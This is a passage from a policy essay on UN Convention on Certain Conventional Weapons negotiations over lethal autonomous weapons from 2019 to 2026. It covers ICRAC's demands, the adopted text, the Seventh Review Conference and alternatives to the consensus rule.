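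These are positive obligations too, but they apply after the harm. The case for them is harder to make than it was for mines, which stay in the ground and keep injuring people after a war. Someone wounded by a drone needs the same care whether a pilot or a computer chose the target, and may never find out which. A duty owed only to victims of autonomous weapons would therefore be hard to administer and to justify to everyone else. The engagement records in the 2019 treaty outline would at least help establish what happened.

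### What the Group adopted

From 2024 the Group worked on a rolling text, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. In a speech to the New York consultations, he presented it as his "best guess" at the elements of a future instrument (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The text covered both what states should prohibit and what they should regulate. The version the Group adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps that structure and resembles ICRAC's demands in several places. This does not show that ICRAC influenced the text, since the ICRC and many governments wanted the same things.

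| Subject | What ICRAC or its members sought | Text adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A definition by function | A definition by what the system can do |
| Prohibitions | A ban on weapons without meaningful human control | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL |
| Human judgement and control | Legal and moral judgement by a person, and control built into the design | Control and human judgement to comply with the law; no reference to ethics or design |
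| Accountability | Somebody legally answerable for an unlawful attack | Measures on responsibility; no reference to traceability |
| Systems that target people | A ban | No ban |
| Victim assistance | Consideration of duties to assist and repair | None |

ICRAC came closest to getting what it wanted on the characterisation of autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Just before the Group adopted the final version, in den Bosch recorded the delegations' understanding that only the system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended (the United Nations has a transcript). This should cover a weapon that can work alone even if an army promises to keep an operator at the controls.

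In den Bosch also counted a weapon as autonomous if it is sent against a class of targets and chooses among them, but apparently not if it is fired at a particular formation that personnel have identified. Amoroso and Tamburrini had drawn almost the same line in 2019, between missiles that divide the tanks in a chosen column among themselves and a missile that searches a designated area for targets.

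The prohibitions are weaker. The December version prohibited the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under that version, states were also not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, apart from a minimum for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and that he feared "should" would weaken obligations states already had.

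Delegates disagreed about which prohibitions remained in the final version. At the preparatory meeting a week later, France said it contained "clear prohibitions", while Cuba regretted that prohibitions had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil complained that the text no longer recognised the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Even the stronger December version lacked the ban ICRAC wanted. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that the draft included positive obligations on human control but did not make clear that a lack of such control warranted a prohibition.

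The passage on human judgement lost its reference to ethics, the part that mattered most to Asaro. In New York he had praised a clause in the rolling text under which a human would assess both "legal obligations and ethical considerations". By December a human still had to assess the legal obligations, but ethics was only to be given "due regard", and the text did not specify by whom. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text does not refer to ethics.

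States also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which makes it less obvious that the control must be human. According to the United Nations, Greece accepted the new order because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. Days earlier, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

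Little of the text on control by design remains. The requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was gone by December 2025, returned in the July 2026 draft and was removed again in September, along with the references to design and development. The Group kept a requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

The December version said that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It told states to hold individuals accountable through a human chain of command and to have ways of investigating incidents. Mexico wanted the final result to be stronger on traceability and accountability. Even the fuller December version would not have closed the accountability gap that worried ICRAC, because it did not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

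None of the drafts from December 2025 onwards banned weapons that target people. In August the ICRC proposed a clause against weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It also asked states to restore the limit to military objectives by nature. It said this limit came from earlier versions, but the December draft had only the looser phrase "military objects". Neither addition appears in delegates' accounts of the final text. The ICRC did not ask for duties to victims to be added.

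### The argument that existing law is enough

The United States argued in a 2019 paper for the Group that IHL is already a comprehensive framework for these weapons and that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. Russia made a similar argument in its own paper that year. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, so an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with them is already illegal. If another weapon can comply, and hits the right target more often than a frightened soldier would, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

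Russia told the September 2026 meeting that its position was unchanged. It saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and thought autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. The United States welcomed the agreement that complying with IHL requires control and human judgement. It asked for more work on how the existing rules apply and on measures to help states comply with them, but did not call for new prohibitions. Both statements are in the United Nations transcript.

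The adopted text is compatible with this view, since prohibiting what IHL already forbids adds no new rule. According to the United Nations, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

Yet the American request for more time weakens the claim that the law is sufficient. If states still have to work out how the rules apply to these weapons, and when they must review a modified weapon, a commander cannot get clear guidance from them today. Austria warned the same meeting of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

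The United States and Russia have the better account of current law on targeting people. An enemy soldier who is still fighting is a lawful target, and no agreed rule of IHL requires a human to select that soldier. ICRAC is asking states to change the law, so its case has to rest on the moral argument and on the risk to soldiers who have stopped fighting. The two sides are closer on targeting objects than they were in 2017. Asaro's version would already let a supervised machine select tanks, radars and missiles, the targets for which the claim of greater accuracy is easiest to believe.

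## The 2019 guiding principles and the limits of consensus

The CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in November 2019. ICRAC had criticised the list that August because it thought the Group was presenting a starting point as an outcome.

### The eleven principles

The Group drew up ten of the principles in August 2018, under Gill's chairmanship, and called them "possible guiding principles". Four deal with law and responsibility. IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must ensure accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must also check whether a new weapon would be illegal, which is already a duty for states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

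Two more cover risks that developers should assess and reduce, including hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. Another is that states should consider how the technology could help armed forces obey the law, a point the United States often makes. The remaining three are about the debate itself: policymakers should not describe the machines as if they were human, policy measures should not hamper peaceful technology, and the CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject.

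In 2019 the Group added a principle on the interaction between humans and machines. This interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law, but it may take various forms and happen at various stages of the weapon's life. The amount needed depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A government could read this as allowing it to limit most human involvement to design and testing, long before an attack. Schwarz had rejected that idea on behalf of ICRAC a year earlier.

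The principles are not legally binding and do not prohibit any weapon. States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and a state that ignores one breaks the law only where the principle repeats an existing duty. The introduction to the principles does say that ethical perspectives, as well as law, should guide the Group's work. The 2019 text goes further on that point than the text the Group adopted in 2026.

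### Asaro's objection

In March 2019 Asaro had sounded hopeful, telling the Group that ICRAC was pleased to hear states move away from defining the technology and towards discussing how to control its use. His statement of 19 August, which ICRAC also published, criticised the Group's draft report. He said the principles were meant to guide the discussion and had never been its goal. He also complained that the draft omitted human control, and that the term "normative framework" left open whether the outcome would have any legal force.

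The final report partly addressed the first complaint. The Group recommended that the parties endorse the principles and planned to use them as a basis for further work in 2020 and 2021, so formally they were still a guide. But in practice they were the Group's main result in three years, and nothing obliged it to produce anything stronger.

Asaro's complaint about human control remained largely justified. No principle requires a person to control an attack. The principle on accountability includes the phrase "human command and control", and the new principle refers only to "human-machine interaction". Elsewhere in the report, states called human judgement essential for complying with the law, but they left the type and degree of control for later discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* blames those two governments, which objected to naming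 human control as a critical issue for the talks.

The final wording on the outcome was "normative and operational framework", which is no clearer than the phrase Asaro had criticised. It could mean a treaty, a political declaration or a collection of good practices. Russia objected even to the possible development of aspects of such a framework, according to Reaching Critical Will. Because the phrase was vague, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could both accept it. But it postponed the question of whether to have a treaty, which they had still not answered seven years later.

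There is still a reasonable case for the principles, because later texts built on them. The elements the Group adopted in September 2026 repeat the principles on responsibility and human command. They are also more specific, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026): states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, be able to deactivate a weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias.

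The principles were only partly responsible for this. The Group had already accepted the main legal points in 2017, before any list of principles existed. Opponents of a treaty could also cite the principles as evidence that states had already dealt with the subject and that it belonged in the CCW, where every state has a veto.

### Consensus from 2018 to 2025

In 2018 ICRAC used the word "consensus" in its everyday sense. In August Sharkey told the Group that ICRAC was pleased with the "general consensus" that people must retain control over weapons, particularly over the critical functions. In November Roser Martínez Quirante, speaking in Spanish for ICRAC at the annual meeting of the parties, also welcomed the general consensus and said that five years of talks had brought a greater understanding of the problems.

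The CCW's consensus rule worked against ICRAC at that same meeting. Russia insisted on cutting the Group's time in 2019 from ten days to seven, and the other states had to accept it. This left less time to discuss human control, without any state having to dispute its importance.

The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, could have opened negotiations but did not. The parties told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the text published by the United Nations. In the 2023 mandate, which the UN (2025) quotes, they asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That was more concrete, but the parties again avoided saying whether the instrument would be a treaty.

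ICRAC's published record does not cover these decisions. In May 2026 its news feed had no entries between August 2019 and April 2025, and its newest entry was from May 2025. ICRAC may still have commented on the decisions, because its website is an incomplete record. In April 2025 the newest item in its archive of statements was from March 2019, although Asaro had spoken again in August 2019. But the feed gives no basis for attributing to ICRAC a view on the 2021 conference, the 2023 mandate or the events of 2026. The campaign it co-founded commented on the conferences, but those comments are the campaign's own.

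Support for negotiations grew while the mandates changed slowly. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the chair's rolling text, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes as a highlight of the session. These states also submitted their statement to the annual meeting in November, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes. That meeting had no general debate in which to discuss it. Delegates went straight to the final report and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

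By August 2026 more than 70 states had declared themselves ready, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. That might have been enough to begin under majority voting, but it changed little because the Group needed consensus. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats at the Group's last session in September doubted that states would agree on anything, because of American and Russian opposition. The Group did adopt its weakened report that day.

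### The Seventh Review Conference

Governments arrived in Geneva in November 2026 with three different plans. The United States proposed a non-binding instrument in a paper of 4 November, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They said states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than hold another round of discussion first.

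Between these two was a draft mandate by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. It allowed two years, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. 日本時事新聞 compares the plans with the decision, using the official final document and the working papers:

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
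|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of unspecified nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A large majority of states supported negotiating an instrument, but fewer supported a legally binding one. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiating an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the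 number that wanted one at 98.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the disruption on the conference's first day, Monday 16 November, to a dispute over the rights of observers such as ICRAC. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted one. According to 日本時事新聞, they also did not adopt rules of procedure or formally review how the convention was working.

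Most of what is known about the bargaining over the mandate comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meetings took place behind closed doors. By his account, the majority started with Schialer's plan for a protocol and gave it up in stages:

- **Thursday evening:** the main provisions were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".
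- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.
- **Friday night:** the protocol became an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said whether the instrument would be binding.
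- **By 3:30:** "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the 2:00 draft. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

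The official document does not name the states that objected, but Løvold's account of Russia's role is credible because other outlets independently reported the same thing. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) appeared on the Friday afternoon, before the last concessions. The American role is less clear. The United States had openly opposed a binding text, and campaigners blamed it alongside Russia, but in Løvold's account of the final hours it was Russia that refused the remaining words.

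The consensus rule favoured the states that minded failure least. The Group's mandate was about to expire, so if the parties had agreed on nothing, the talks would have ended. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than states that had spent nine years on the Group. Each concession by the majority therefore weakened the text without giving Russia a reason to stop objecting.

Under the decision, the Group is to draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The Group will specify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report, due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028, must contain a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session will run from 1 to 5 March 2027. The parties also formally endorsed the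 elements from September and added one full-time post to the convention's small support unit.

This is some progress, because in 2021 the parties used the verb "elaborate" only for "possible measures", and now they use it for a complete instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Schwarz, speaking as a professor and not for ICRAC, described it to Løvold as a "damp squib outcome". The sceptics have the stronger case on the central issue, because any party can still block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, just as it could have in 2026.

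### Ways around the veto

In her paper on voting in the CCW, Rosert argues for majority decisions within the convention, which would keep the expertise and existing work in one place. The UN's legal office thought voting permissible, but the parties would first have to decide to vote, and opponents would insist that this decision also requires consensus. The 2026 conference had no agreed rules of procedure and still worked by consensus. The new mandate again requires consensus, so the earliest realistic occasion for a vote is the meeting that receives the Group's report in 2028.

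The General Assembly already takes votes, and it includes the UN members that have not joined the CCW. Its majority could open negotiations under rules that allow voting. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. Bolton argued for the value of the New York forum when he addressed the consultations there in May 2025. ICRAC could raise subjects there that the Group had neglected.

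A group of willing states could also write a treaty outside the UN. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to write one on anti-personnel mines, and they signed it fourteen months later. A similar process led by Norway produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons must now go elsewhere.

The main objection is that such a treaty would cover few of the weapons that matter. China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of both the mine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States did not join, Japan would be accepting limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. This worry became harder to dismiss in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

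But consensus does not solve this problem either. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and the protocol on blinding lasers, which is widely seen as a success, had 111 parties in May 2026. Russia could let an autonomous weapons protocol pass and then never ratify it. The consensus rule gives the military powers control over the text without obliging them to follow it. They may be more willing to join a protocol that they helped to write, but judging by the drafts of November 2026, it would contain little.

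Supporters of a separate treaty also expect it to influence states that stay outside. Trade in anti-personnel mines largely stopped even though some of the biggest producers never joined the ban. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that this would be harder to repeat with autonomous weapons because outside observers could not easily tell an autonomous drone from a remote-controlled one.

The absence of the major powers from a treaty matters more for some of ICRAC's arguments than for others. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, a treaty among willing states prevents some of that wrong, because each member gives up such killing whatever its rivals do. But a treaty does nothing to reduce the danger of two rival armed forces' drone swarms starting a battle by mistake if it leaves both forces out.
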